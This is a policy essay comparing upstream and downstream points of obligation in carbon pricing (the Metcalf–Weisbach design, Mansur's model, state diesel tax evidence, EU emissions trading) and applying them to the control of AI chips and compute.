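# Where to place the legal duty in AI compute control: what upstream and downstream carbon pricing can teach

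## What a point of obligation is, in fuel and in AI chips

A law that limits greenhouse gas emissions has to specify who must obey it. It can apply to the companies that mine coal and refine oil, or to the power plants, factories and drivers that burn the fuel. Lawmakers who want to control the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. The specialized chips that train and run AI models pass from chip factories to data centers and on to the companies that build the models, and the law could place the duty at any of those stages. AI compute, the processing capacity of those chips, attracts regulators because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, governments can detect, count and withhold chips since they are physical goods, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

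### Carbon taxes and cap-and-trade

A carbon tax sets a price on each ton of greenhouse gas and lets firms decide how much to emit. Suppose the tax is $50 a ton. A factory owner who can cut emissions for $30 a ton saves money by cutting, while one whose cuts would cost $80 a ton pays the tax instead. Economists use the term abatement for such cuts and for any other action that reduces a regulated harm. The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *What is Carbon Pricing?* points out that the government knows the price in advance but not how far emissions will fall. According to the United Nations handbook on carbon taxation for developing countries, a government can tax emissions at their source or tax fuel by weight or volume, at a rate that reflects its carbon content. Taxing fuel spares the tax office from having to measure emissions.

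Cap-and-trade fixes the quantity of emissions and lets the price move. The government decides how many tons firms may emit in total, gives away or auctions that many permits, and requires each firm to hold a permit for every ton it emits. Firms can trade these permits. If permits sell for $50, a factory that can cut emissions for $30 a ton will do so and sell its spare permits, while a factory whose cuts would cost $80 a ton will buy permits instead. In theory a tax and a cap can produce the same emissions at the same price, and in practice the distinction isn't always clear. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists a fixed permit price for Germany's trading system, which makes it work much like a tax. The dashboard counts 47 carbon taxes and 40 trading systems in force in 2026. Together they cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and raised more than $107 billion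 in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

### Who must comply, and who bears the cost

Neither instrument determines which stage of the fuel's supply chain bears the duty. The point of obligation is the stage whose firms must by law report, pay, hold permits or obey a limit. (Climate economists often call it the "point of regulation".) To set it, a law must specify both the event that triggers the duty and the person who bears it. According to the National Law Review, some American carbon tax proposals specify both, taxing the delivery of crude oil to a refinery and requiring the refinery's operator to pay. Others name only the event, such as the first sale of natural gas from a well, and leave open whether the buyer or the seller owes the tax. The Treasury Department would then probably have to decide.

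The firm that owes the money may not be the one that ends up poorer. Suppose a tax on refineries comes to 40 cents a gallon. The refinery operator sends all 40 cents to the government. If the price of its gasoline then rises by 30 cents, its customers bear three quarters of the tax and the operator bears the rest. That three quarters is the pass-through, the share of a tax that shows up in the price the next buyer pays. In a competitive market it depends on how strongly each side reacts to price:

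pass-through = S / (S + D)

Here S is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases. If S is 3 and D is 1, pass-through is 3/4. The formula does not depend on who pays the government, so moving the duty from the refinery to the gasoline station would not change how buyers and sellers split the cost. In a widely cited design for an American carbon tax, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) concluded from this principle that a government can collect the tax at whichever stage makes collection cheapest.

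The principle has limits even for taxes. Slemrod (2008), in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?*, argued that it fails wherever people avoid or evade tax, as they do in every real tax system, because some payers are easier to police than others. It can also fail where the state controls prices. The United Nations handbook gives the example of a firm that cannot legally raise its price. The tax comes out of the firm's profits, and because the price stays the same, its customers keep buying as before in the short term.

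The principle applies even less widely to AI, because many proposed duties are not payments. For these duties, it matters a good deal who must comply. A refinery can pass a tax on to drivers through its prices, but a chip factory that must refuse forbidden customers cannot pass on that duty in the same way, and it can comply only if it knows who its customers are.

### The gasoline chain

The terms "upstream" and "downstream" are common throughout the carbon debate but less exact than they sound. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, shows why by following gasoline from the oil well to the car, using American figures from around 2008 to 2010.

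Oil companies extract the crude, most of it at that time outside the United States. Pipelines and tankers carry it to refineries, of which the country had about 150. The gasoline then goes, usually by pipeline, to about 390 major wholesale racks, the depots where trucks fill up. The trucks supply roughly 105,000 gasoline stations, where drivers fill more than 244 million registered vehicles. Every link releases some carbon dioxide, but the vast majority comes from the vehicles. The number of refineries has since fallen slightly, to 130 operable refineries at the start of 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. refining capacity decreased during 2025* (2026).

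Along a given supply chain, upstream means nearer the source of an input, and downstream means nearer its final use. A wholesale rack is downstream of a refinery and upstream of a gasoline station, so a lawmaker told only to "regulate upstream" does not know whether to bind drillers, refiners or wholesalers. The number of firms differs greatly between these stages, and it does not simply shrink toward the source. Mansur notes that more firms extract oil around the world than own American refineries. The stage with the fewest firms is partway along the chain. But about 12% of the gasoline that Americans used in those years was imported already refined, so a duty on refineries alone would have missed it. To raise coverage, the share of total emissions that passes through the regulated firms, the law would have to bind importers as well.

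The meanings of "upstream" and "downstream" vary by industry. For gasoline, "upstream" usually means refineries. Mansur writes that for electricity, "upstream" means power plants and "downstream" means the companies that retail the power, although a power plant is downstream of a coal mine. Tsai (2026), in *Accounting burden in carbon tax, cap and trade, CBAM*, calls power plants "midstream" and uses "downstream" only for charges on the carbon in imported goods. The World Bank's dashboard labels Chile's carbon tax "downstream" and the European Union's trading system "point source", though both cover power generation and industry. None of these uses is wrong, but the labels are not very informative unless the writer also names the stage.

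### The AI chip chain

The AI supply chain has more links than the gasoline supply chain. The table follows it from the tools to the finished model and draws mainly on the OECD survey *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The last column gives an example of an event to which a law could attach a duty.

| Stage | What happens there | Possible event for a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Toolmakers build the equipment for chip factories, including the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers | Sale of a machine |
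| Fabs | Factories make chips on the wafers, often to another company's design | Shipment of finished wafers |
| Memory makers | Manufacturers produce the separate chips that hold data and feed it to the processor | Sale of memory for AI processors |
| Packagers | Plants join finished chips and memory into a working AI processor and test it | Completion of a processor |
| Chip designers | Engineers lay out the circuits; the design company usually owns and sells the result | Sale of a processor |
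| Server makers | Manufacturers mount AI processors in computers, along with networking and other parts | Delivery of a server |
| Data centers | Operators house the servers and supply power, cooling and network connections | Installation of chips |
| Cloud customers | Companies and researchers rent computing capacity over a network, often without owning a chip | Signing of a rental contract |
| Training runs | Developers use compute continuously to create or improve a model | Start of a run above a set size |
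| Inference | Operators run the trained model, often in many copies, to do work for users | Provision of a service |

The supply chain starts before the first row, because toolmakers have suppliers of their own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes controls on parts those suppliers make, such as the optics and lasers that go into lithography machines. It also proposes controls on supplies that fabs consume, such as ultra-pure gases and the masks that carry a circuit's pattern.

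Chip designers are hard to place in a single row. A company such as Nvidia designs a processor, pays other firms to manufacture and package it, and then sells the finished product. A rule "on chip designers" could therefore apply to the design at the start of production or the sale at the end. Other companies belong in several rows. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centers, rents out computing capacity and builds the Gemini models. A law that bound Google without naming an event would leave unclear when the duty applied, much as the gas tax that names no taxpayer leaves unclear who must pay.

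A regulator can follow a physical object down the chain as far as the data center. Training and inference, at the bottom of the table, are uses of that object, and they can share the same equipment. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the cloud companies that allocate chips for training also serve inference requests. A government that wanted to stop either training or inference while allowing the other would need a way to tell them apart, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that the technical means of doing so are still prototypes and demonstrations.

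Writers on AI use "upstream" as loosely as writers on climate do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses "upstream controls" to mean restrictions on lithography. *Beyond Training* calls a trained model the "upstream" product and the companies that adapt it "downstream" developers. The company that trained the model is therefore upstream in *Beyond Training*, but near the downstream end of a chain that starts with lithography.

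### Four aims of compute control

The best stage depends on what the government wants. Two of the aims below, changing the overall pace of AI progress and preventing risky training runs, appear in Sastry and colleagues' list of possible compute policies. Governments already pursue another through export controls on chips, and the last is familiar from carbon taxes.

Slowing growth in total compute is the aim most like a cap on carbon. A government pursuing it needs to know how many AI chips enter the world and how powerful they are, but not who buys them. It could place the legal duty at any stage that all new AI chips must pass through. An early stage is attractive because, as *The Closing Window* points out, new chips are easier to track when they come from a small number of sources.

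A rule meant to deny chips to certain buyers depends on knowing who the buyers are. A fab knows which designer placed an order but may know nothing about the company that will run the chip, so at least part of the duty has to rest on whoever deals with that company. It could fall on sellers, and also on cloud providers, because a buyer who cannot purchase chips may still be able to rent them. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the United States require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must check the identity of theirs. Such a duty is an end-use rule, meaning one that depends on who holds a product or what it is used for. Carbon pricing has little need for end-use rules because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

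If the government wants to stop particular training runs, knowing who bought the chips is not enough, because a permitted company with permitted chips could still start a run that the government wants to prevent. Someone has to know what the chips are doing, which suggests placing the duty on the data center, the cloud provider or the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes licenses that developers would need before any training run above a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of this kind, at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but crossing it gives the developer extra obligations and does not by itself stop the run.

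A government that wants to raise revenue would look for a stage where sales are easy to value and taxpayers are easy to find, and several stages might qualify. But raising revenue conflicts with the goal of limiting compute. A tax that deters chip purchases collects less revenue, while compute keeps growing if buyers pay the tax and keep buying. A government that wants both should decide which goal it would give up, because the answer affects the tax rate as well as the stage to tax.

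Two governments with the same aim could still place the legal duty at different points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that monitoring data centers may be enough for rules inside one country, where the regulator faces little determined resistance. It favors tracking chips from production onward for agreements between rival states, because a state could build a secret data center or spread one training run over several sites.

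So "upstream or downstream?" is too loose a question to answer for AI, as it is for fuel. A better question is whether carbon economists' reason for regulating a few firms early in the supply chain also applies to AI chips. Their reason was that a given amount of fuel releases nearly the same carbon wherever anyone burns it, so regulating a few thousand fuel companies can cover the emissions of hundreds of millions of emitters.

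## The carbon case for regulating few firms early

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, by the economist Gilbert Metcalf and the law professor David Weisbach. They went through the American energy system fuel by fuel, looking for the stage at which the government could tax the fewest firms while leaving little carbon untaxed. They concluded that collecting a tax at fewer than 3,000 points would cover about 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and that covering almost 90% would cost only modestly more.

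### Two principles

A gallon of gasoline contains a certain amount of carbon, and almost all of it turns into carbon dioxide when the gasoline burns, whether in a new hybrid or an old truck. The hybrid emits less per mile only because it burns less gasoline. A tax office can therefore use the amount of fuel leaving a refinery to calculate, to within a small margin, how much carbon dioxide drivers will emit. Tsai compares this to finding the weight of an ice cube, either by weighing the tray or by measuring the water that went into it. The main exception is fuel that nobody burns, such as the oil in asphalt, for which Metcalf and Weisbach would give a credit.

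The other principle, the economic one behind pass-through, is that who bears a tax does not depend on who pays it to the government. Lawmakers can therefore choose the taxpayer for convenience. Refiners are more convenient to tax than drivers because there are far fewer of them and each owes so much that auditing it costs little compared with the tax it pays.

The argument depends on both principles. If the carbon in a gallon of fuel did not predict emissions, a fuel tax would charge some people too much and others too little. If refiners could not raise their prices, the tax would be the right size, but drivers would have no reason to drive less. Metcalf and Weisbach worried that electricity might be such a case, because state regulators often set the rates. They expected a tax on coal or gas to reach customers as an ordinary fuel cost, if regulators allowed it. They were less hopeful about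 a cap-and-trade system that gave utilities free permits. Using a free permit has a real cost, because the utility can no longer sell it, but regulators are unlikely to let the utility charge customers for something it got for free.

Some critics also feared that powerful firms would mark up the carbon charge at every stage, so an early charge would grow before it reached the customer. Mansur answers with a model in which one monopolist sells to another, which sells to the public. If neither can change how much carbon each unit of fuel releases, the final price is the same whichever of them pays the charge. Chiu, Mansley and Morgan had already reached a similar result in a 1998 paper on where to fight the illegal drug trade.

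### Petroleum, natural gas and coal

The table shows the main stages that Metcalf and Weisbach compared, with counts from 2006 to 2008. The second column gives each fuel's share of American greenhouse gas emissions in 2006.

| Fuel | Share of emissions | Possible places for the tax | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 34% | 146 refineries, or 247 million vehicles and many other users | Refineries |
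| Natural gas | 16% | About 450,000 wells, the 500 largest well operators, or 530 large processing plants | Operators or processing plants |
| Coal | 29% | 1,438 mines, or 1,470 coal-fired generating units plus industrial users | Mines |

Petroleum was the easiest choice. A refinery separates crude oil into products, so the government can tax each product according to its carbon and leave out tar, which nobody burns. Imported crude needs no special rule because it has to pass through a refinery. Imported gasoline and other refined products, about 3.5 million barrels a day at the time, would need a separate charge at the border. The law would also have to define the taxable event carefully, because refineries often swap inventory and taxing every transfer could tax the same oil twice.

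Natural gas shows why "regulate as early as possible" is poor advice. The earliest stage is the well, and the country had hundreds of thousands of wells. But a few companies ran most of the large ones, and the top 500 operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Those operators already paid state taxes on the gas they extracted, so the states had the production data. The other option was to regulate processing plants, which remove water vapor and impurities before the gas enters a pipeline.

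A tax on the top 500 operators would exempt the small ones, while a tax on processing plants would miss gas dry enough to go straight into the pipeline, including most coal-bed gas. Metcalf and Weisbach cite Joel Bluestein's estimate that taxing processors and importers alone would cover only about 70% of the gas sector's emissions, so they would also tax the large producers who bypass the plants. Imports were simple to cover because gas could cross the border at only 55 places. Metcalf and Weisbach thought either option could be sensible.

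Surprisingly, taxing coal early hardly reduces the number of taxpayers. There were 1,438 mines and 1,470 generating units, and fewer power plants than units because many plants have several. Metcalf and Weisbach had good reasons to prefer taxing the mines, but these concerned coverage and paperwork and had little to do with the number of firms. Power plants burned about 93% of American coal, so a tax on them would have required a second tax on the factories that burned most of the rest. Mines also release methane, a potent greenhouse gas, and their owners could pay for that on the same tax return.

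The 146 refineries, 530 gas processors, 1,438 mines and 55 border points add up to 2,169. That leaves room under the 3,000 limit for importers of refined fuel and for gas producers who bypass the processing plants. Only the coal mines are at the start of their supply chain. Metcalf and Weisbach looked for a place "between extraction and consumption" where the government could most easily tax nearly all of a fuel.

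### From 80% to 90%

Burning fossil fuel accounted for about 80% of American emissions. The remaining 20% came from sources as different as cement kilns, cattle and refrigerants. Metcalf and Weisbach would widen the tax until the benefit of adding another source no longer exceeds the cost of administering it. Adding sources is beneficial because some of them can cut emissions more cheaply than the firms already paying. They judged that about half of the remaining emissions would pass this test, bringing the tax's coverage to almost 90%. They had estimates of the cost of cutting emissions but not of administering the tax for these sources, so the "modest" extra expense is a judgment about each industry.

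Some of these sources are as easy to tax as refineries. The country had 116 cement plants, 23 steel mills and about 1,800 landfills. Farm soil is much harder to tax. Its nitrous oxide made up nearly 4% of national emissions, but the amount a field releases depends on the soil's texture and on how the farmer waters and tills it. A tax on fertilizer would be easy to collect but only roughly related to the harm. It might also lead farmers to use manure instead, which releases nitrous oxide too.

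Taxing refrigerant production would be simple, because only five companies made the main type in the United States. But the gas does its damage when it leaks out of air conditioners and other equipment, sometimes years after the sale. Metcalf and Weisbach suggested taxing production and refunding the tax to anyone who recovered the gas when scrapping the equipment. A tax on new production would still miss the gases already in equipment, which amounted to almost 21 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about three times the annual emissions of the United States. Metcalf and Weisbach would have paid the refund on those gases too, although nobody had paid tax on them.

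### What an early duty gives up

Taxing fuel instead of emissions has a drawback, which Mansur sets out in a simple model. A firm can reduce its emissions by producing less, switching to a cleaner fuel, or capturing the pollution before it leaves the chimney. A tax on emissions rewards all three, but a tax on fuel rewards only the first two, because a firm that captures its pollution still buys the same fuel and pays the same tax.

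The best-known example of capture is the scrubber, a device that removes sulfur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. In 1990 the United States capped sulfur dioxide from power plants, and many plants complied by installing scrubbers. If Congress had instead taxed the sulfur in coal, a scrubber would not have lowered a plant's tax bill. For example, if a plant could avoid a ton of sulfur dioxide for $300 with a scrubber or for $500 by buying low-sulfur coal, a tax above $500 a ton would have led it to buy the coal, and society would have paid $200 more than necessary for each ton avoided. Engineers would also have had little reason to invent a better scrubber. Mansur does not estimate what such a tax would have cost, but he judges from the number of scrubbers that it could have been a great deal.

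He calls this loss the additional cost of an input-based rule. It is the extra amount that firms must spend to reach the same emissions target because the rule does not reward some of the cheaper ways of getting there. It is zero at the stage where the pollution occurs, and Mansur expects it to grow with distance from that stage in either direction. Against it he sets the cost of supervision:

cost of regulating a stage = forgone abatement + (number of firms × cost of supervising each firm)

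The best stage is the one with the lowest total. Mansur's full version adds terms for leakage and for mistakes in awarding credits. For gasoline, the best stage is the refinery. If it cost $100 a year to supervise each of 250 million vehicles, the bill would be $25 billion. Supervising 150 refineries would cost $150 million even at $1 million each. Regulating vehicles would be worthwhile only if it saved society almost $25 billion a year by leading drivers to capture carbon at the tailpipe, but drivers had no practical way to do that.

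The rule is less favorable to an early duty on coal. Mines and generating units are about equally numerous, so if each costs the same to supervise, total supervision costs are similar and the choice depends on forgone abatement. Carbon capture is also most plausible at power plants. If it became cheap, the rule would favor regulating the plants, unless the government gave them credits for the carbon they captured. Metcalf and Weisbach acknowledge that if most utilities claimed such credits, they would be in the tax system anyway, and a duty on mines might save little paperwork. Mansur likewise allows that it could be best to regulate refineries for emissions from cars but to regulate large stationary plants directly. A government that mixed stages would need to avoid charging twice for the same carbon, which could happen if a refinery paid for fuel oil and then sold it to a power plant that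 also paid.

In *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, Williams (2012) thought that Mansur had been too cautious. Williams agreed that no stage is best for every pollutant. For carbon, however, he thought an early duty would sacrifice almost nothing, because carbon capture was not yet economic, and would gain a great deal, because the early stages had far fewer firms to regulate. He added that this could change if capture became viable or if technology made it much cheaper to supervise many emitters. Mansur also expected supervision costs to fall, and thought that regulating 250 million vehicles might one day be feasible.

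### Whether people notice an early tax

Supporters of downstream rules object that people respond more to a charge they can see. Drivers might not notice paying a little more per gallon, but they might drive less if they had to hold permits for their own car's emissions. *Transportation and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading* (Winkelman, Hargrave and Vanderlan, 1999) reports that advocates of downstream trading expected direct responsibility to motivate drivers more than an increase in fuel prices.

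Metcalf and Weisbach doubted that the effect would be large. They expected gasoline sellers to advertise how much of the price was tax, so buyers would still see it. They also thought electric utilities and factories, which buy a great deal of fuel, were unlikely to overlook a cost just because it was included in the price.

Mansur goes further and argues that consumer psychology may favor an early tax. He cites a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft of alcohol consumption in American states from 1970 to 2003. Drinkers responded more to taxes already in the shelf price than to sales taxes added at the register. An early carbon tax is also in the shelf price. The study compared two taxes on the same purchase, so it cannot show how drivers would behave if they had to manage their own permits. But even if personal permits changed behavior more, the improvement would have to justify the cost of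 supervising hundreds of millions of drivers.

### Origins in the 1990s

Economists had worked out most of this argument a decade before Metcalf and Weisbach. In 1997 the United States agreed in Kyoto to limit its greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 7% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Fischer, Kerr and Toman (1998), in *Using Emissions Trading to Regulate U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, considered how a national permit system could meet that target. Carbon dioxide came from many millions of sources, and precise measurement was affordable only at large boilers. They therefore proposed requiring permits for fuel, whose carbon content was almost perfectly correlated with emissions. They also stated the economic principle about who bears a tax, and complained that advocates of downstream trading often misunderstood it.

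The detailed plan came in March 1998 from Tim Hargrave of the Center for Clean Air Policy, a Washington research group. According to a summary by Winkelman and colleagues, it would have covered 175 refiners, 200 oil importers, and 875 gas processors and pipeline companies. These firms already tracked the volumes they handled. For coal, the plan covered preparation plants, which clean the coal after it leaves the mine. Cramton and Kerr (2002), in *Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions*, counted about 550 of these plants, well under half the number of mines that Metcalf and Weisbach would later propose to tax. Mines would also have needed permits for any coal that skipped the preparation plants.

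*An Evaluation of Cap-and-Trade Programs for Reducing U.S. Carbon Emissions* (Dinan, 2001), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, cites the Center's estimate that the whole system would have had fewer than 2,000 permit holders. By comparison, the country had about 380,000 industrial establishments, plus all its homes and cars. A program limited to power plants would have been cheap to run, but it would have covered only about 40% of carbon emissions. Factories could also have avoided the higher electricity prices by generating their own power.

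When few firms hold permits, one of them may be large enough to manipulate the permit market. Cramton and Kerr checked for this and found little danger, since the largest buyer, the coal company Peabody, would have needed only 5.6% of the permits.

Researchers also considered regulating an even smaller group, the about 50 major companies that made road vehicles, by requiring them to hold permits for the emissions of the cars they sold. Winkelman and colleagues saw some appeal in this, because car makers decide which engines to develop, and it was unclear whether fuel prices alone would encourage as much innovation. But a car maker does not know how far its customers will drive, so regulators would have had to estimate each model's emissions. A duty that applied only to new cars would also have missed every car already on the road. Fischer and colleagues objected that such a rule would do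 nothing to discourage driving and would encourage people to keep old, inefficient cars longer.

The comparison matters for AI because a chip is more like a car than a gallon of gasoline. It lasts for years, and what it does depends on its owner. There were fewer car makers than refiners, but the car makers were still a worse place for the duty, so having few firms to regulate is not enough reason to choose a point in the supply chain.

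The early proposals also faced political trouble. Fischer and colleagues warned that an upstream permit system might be unpopular because it looked like a carbon tax. Cramton and Kerr wrote that the energy industry was lobbying for free permits, and feared that the wish to hand them out would lead lawmakers to regulate electric utilities and large industrial users and exempt other sectors. Williams saw an advantage in regulating early because it makes exemptions harder to grant. Lawmakers often exempt a favored group, such as the owners of older cars, but this is much harder when the rule applies to a refinery, which sells the same gasoline to everyone. This makes an early rule more efficient, but it also gives those who would have won an exemption a reason to oppose it.

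### Conditions for the argument

The argument works for carbon because fossil fuel meets several conditions, at least approximately:

- Nearly all of the input passes through a stage with few enough firms to supervise, and supervising the users directly would cost much more.
- A unit of the input does about the same harm whoever uses it and whatever they use it for. Gasoline meets this condition and fertilizer does not.
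- Users have few cheap ways to reduce the harm other than using less of the input, or the government can reliably give them credit for the ways they do have.
- The regulated firms can pass the duty along through their prices and do not need to know who the final users are.
- Users cannot easily turn to supplies that the rule does not reach, whether these come from abroad or were already in use when the rule began.

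## What happened when fuel was taxed at different stages

American diesel taxes offer a rare test of two of these conditions, that an early stage is cheaper to supervise and that firms there can pass the charge along. States collect the tax at different stages of the supply chain, and many changed the stage between the 1980s and the 2000s. In *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013) used those changes to test the principle that it does not matter who pays the government. They found that it did matter, because buyers bore more of the tax and states collected more of it when collection moved from filling stations to wholesalers.

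### State diesel taxes

Diesel goes from the refinery to a bulk terminal, where a company called a prime supplier holds it. Regional distributors buy it there and deliver it to filling stations, or directly to large users such as trucking companies. A state can collect its tax from prime suppliers, distributors or retailers. In 1986, 37 states collected from distributors and the rest from retailers. In 1993, Michigan became the first to collect from prime suppliers. By the end of 2006, 20 states did so, and only New Jersey and Oregon still collected from retailers.

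Of the 29 changes in those two decades, 28 moved the duty upstream. Eight states moved it from retailers to distributors, five from retailers to prime suppliers and fifteen from distributors to prime suppliers. Only New Jersey moved it downstream. The federal government also moved its own diesel tax upstream, from retailers to distributors in 1988 and to prime suppliers in 1994.

Because the states switched on different dates, Kopczuk and colleagues could separate the effect of the switch from whatever else was happening to diesel prices. They tracked monthly retail prices, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide price swings, and measured how much a change in a state's tax moved the retail price under each arrangement. To measure the effect on revenue, they used the number of gallons on which state tax was paid each year.

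| Who pays the state | Rise in the retail price from a 10-cent tax | Taxed gallons, compared with collection from retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8.8 cents | – |
| Distributor | 9.8 cents | 6.7% more |
| Prime supplier | 10.9 cents | 8.2% more |

Pass-through was about 88% when retailers paid the tax, 98% when distributors paid and 109% when prime suppliers paid. The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from 100%. The difference between retailers and prime suppliers is clear, but the difference between retailers and distributors is less certain, since a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

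At an unchanged tax rate, 8% more taxed gallons means 8% more revenue. Nearly all of that gain came from moving tax collection away from retailers. States that moved collection from distributors to prime suppliers saw no detectable change in taxed gallons, even though they had fewer firms to monitor.

### Evasion as the explanation

Drivers had no reason to buy more diesel when its price went up, so the extra taxed gallons were probably gallons that retailers had been hiding. Evasion would also explain the prices. Suppose the tax is 30 cents and every station hides one gallon in ten. Each station then pays an average of 27 cents a gallon, and competition between them keeps the price increase to 27 cents. In the simplest version of the model, where all stations are alike and new ones can open freely:

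pass-through = 1 − share of sales hidden from the tax office

By this formula, a pass-through of 88% would mean that retailers hid about 12% of their sales. The increase in taxed gallons implies a somewhat smaller figure, but the estimates are close enough to support the same explanation.

In the model, a higher tax makes evasion more profitable, so it attracts stations that are good at evading and drives out some that are not, including honest ones. Kopczuk and colleagues add that firms skilled at evasion would want the government to collect the tax at their own stage, and would lobby for it. Lawmakers might therefore be suspicious of an industry that volunteers for the duty.

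Taxing fuel at an early stage does not prevent every kind of fraud. Diesel for farms and home heating was exempt from the tax, so a distributor could report a load as heating fuel and sell it to a filling station. Distributors could also buy fuel in a low-tax state and sell it in a high-tax one, or claim to export fuel that never left the state. Collecting the tax from retailers makes these schemes harder, because a station's location is known and it sells most of its diesel to vehicles on the road.

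When retailers owed the tax, they could underreport their sales, and the tax authorities had many of them to watch, compared with only 1,343 active bulk terminals in the whole country. When distributors owed it, some ran "daisy chains", in which a load passed on paper through dummy companies until the one that owed the tax vanished. It was unclear from theory alone which stage would lose the most revenue, but in the data it appears to have been retail.

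### Limits of the diesel study

States did not choose at random which businesses would collect the fuel tax. A state might have moved the duty to prime suppliers because it had few terminals, and the number of terminals could itself affect prices. Kopczuk and colleagues compared the states' incomes, industries, populations and politics and found little that predicted a switch. They acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could still have mattered. For example, if a legislature worried about fuel fraud hired more auditors in the same year that it moved the tax, the estimated effect of the move would include some of the auditors' effect.

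To check for slower changes, they tested whether pass-through was already drifting upward in the states that switched. It was not, but the data become thin when divided up this way. In states that moved the tax from retailers to distributors, the estimates imply that a 10-cent tax raised the price by almost 14 cents after the switch, which is hard to believe. In states that moved it from distributors to prime suppliers, the estimated increase stayed the same size but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

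Wholesale prices also support the main result. If prime suppliers pass on more of the tax, the increase should appear first in the wholesale price, and it did. Once the researchers accounted for the wholesale price, prime-supplier collection had almost no further effect on the retail price. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016), the later journal version, again finds that moving collection upstream from retailers raises pass-through and that collecting from wholesalers brings in more revenue.

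No state collected diesel tax from drivers, so the study compares three stages that are all upstream of the exhaust pipe. It still corrects the carbon literature, where Fischer and colleagues, like Metcalf, had argued that early and late charges would have the same effect on prices. The effects differ when there is evasion, and this strengthens the case for an early charge, because a late one loses revenue and gives buyers a weaker incentive to cut their fuel use.

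### Carbon markets at different stages

No government has run a comparable experiment with carbon, but carbon markets do regulate different stages, and the European Union will soon have both an upstream and a downstream market. Its original Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, puts the duty on those who burn the fuel. In 2024 it covered 8,704 power plants, heating plants and factories, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies (European Commission, *Technical information*, 2025). Together they account for about 40% of the EU's emissions (European Commission, *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024*, 2025).

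That is already four times the number of firms that Metcalf and Weisbach needed to cover 80% of American emissions. More than half of the plants, 4,872, are in a category for those that emit less than 25,000 tons a year. Even if each had emitted 25,000 tons, together they would have produced less than 12% of the emissions from all the plants. Governments may exempt small plants that they regulate in some other way, and fifteen countries did so in 2024. The 621 exempted plants together emitted 0.3% as much as the plants that remained.

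The second system, known as ETS2, will cover road transport, buildings and small industry. The EU has put the duty upstream, on fuel suppliers, who must report the carbon in the fuel they release for consumption and hold a permit for each ton. Drivers and households have no duty. Suppliers have had to monitor their fuel since 2025. ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets, reports that permit auctions will begin in 2027, and the Commission's *About the ETS2* gives 2028 as the year the system becomes fully operational.

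The EU will regulate similar amounts of carbon at opposite ends of the fuel chain. Before the delay, the Commission had set the new system's 2027 cap at 1.036 billion tons. Plants in the original system emitted 1.033 billion tons in 2024.

California combines upstream and downstream regulation in a single market, where large plants hold permits for their own emissions and fuel suppliers hold them for the gasoline, diesel and natural gas that smaller users burn. New Zealand regulates mostly upstream, placing the duty on companies that import fuel, mine coal or extract natural gas. China's national market regulates power plants and, more recently, makers of steel, cement and aluminum. Where these systems cover cars and homes, they place the duty on fuel suppliers, and none of them requires drivers to hold permits.

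### Supervising thousands of plants

The European system shows that a government can regulate downstream when the emitters are large. In 2024 the participating countries fined 31 plants (about 0.4%) and 11 aircraft operators (about 3%) for failing to hand in enough permits. Few fines can mean either good compliance or weak inspection. Most national authorities checked every plant's report for completeness, but the share they analyzed in detail varied. It was 27% in Germany, 30% in France and 5% in Sweden. The system also relies on private verifiers, hired by the plants' operators, to confirm the figures.

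Government fees give a rough idea of the cost of collection. Denmark charges each plant €6,874 a year. If all 8,704 plants paid that much, the total would be about €60 million, or 0.15% of the €38.8 billion that the system raised in 2024. Fees may not match what governments spend, and they exclude what firms pay for measurement and verification. But the estimate suggests that regulating a few hundred fuel companies instead of these plants would save governments little compared with what the system raises.

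No one has extended the plant-by-plant method to cars, because supervising a car would cost far more than its permits. Permits sold for about €65 a ton on average in 2024, so a plant that emitted 500,000 tons would have needed permits worth more than €32 million. A supervision fee of €6,874 is trivial by comparison. A car that emits three tons a year would need permits worth less than €200, and the same fee would be 35 times that amount.

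### Why governments regulated further downstream

In 2009, Metcalf and Weisbach knew of no upstream carbon pricing system. Governments had chosen the more expensive downstream approach, and the two suggested two possible reasons in a footnote. One was that European drivers already paid high taxes on motor fuel, so governments may have wanted to leave transport out. A charge on power plants and factories excludes transport automatically, while a charge on refineries would have needed a special exemption for most of what they sell.

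The other reason was free permits. A government that regulates power plants and factories can give them free permits to win the support of the industries most able to block the law. The European figures are consistent with this. In 2024 the EU auctioned about 593 million permits and gave its plants about 497 million for free, worth roughly €32 billion at that year's average price. It will auction every permit in its new upstream system.

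However, free permits do not require a downstream system. Metcalf and Weisbach point out that a carbon tax can achieve the same result by exempting a fixed amount of each firm's emissions. The firm still pays the full rate on its last ton, so it has the same reason to cut emissions. Metcalf and Weisbach's two explanations are also guesses about motive, which they did not test against the record of how the EU made its decision.

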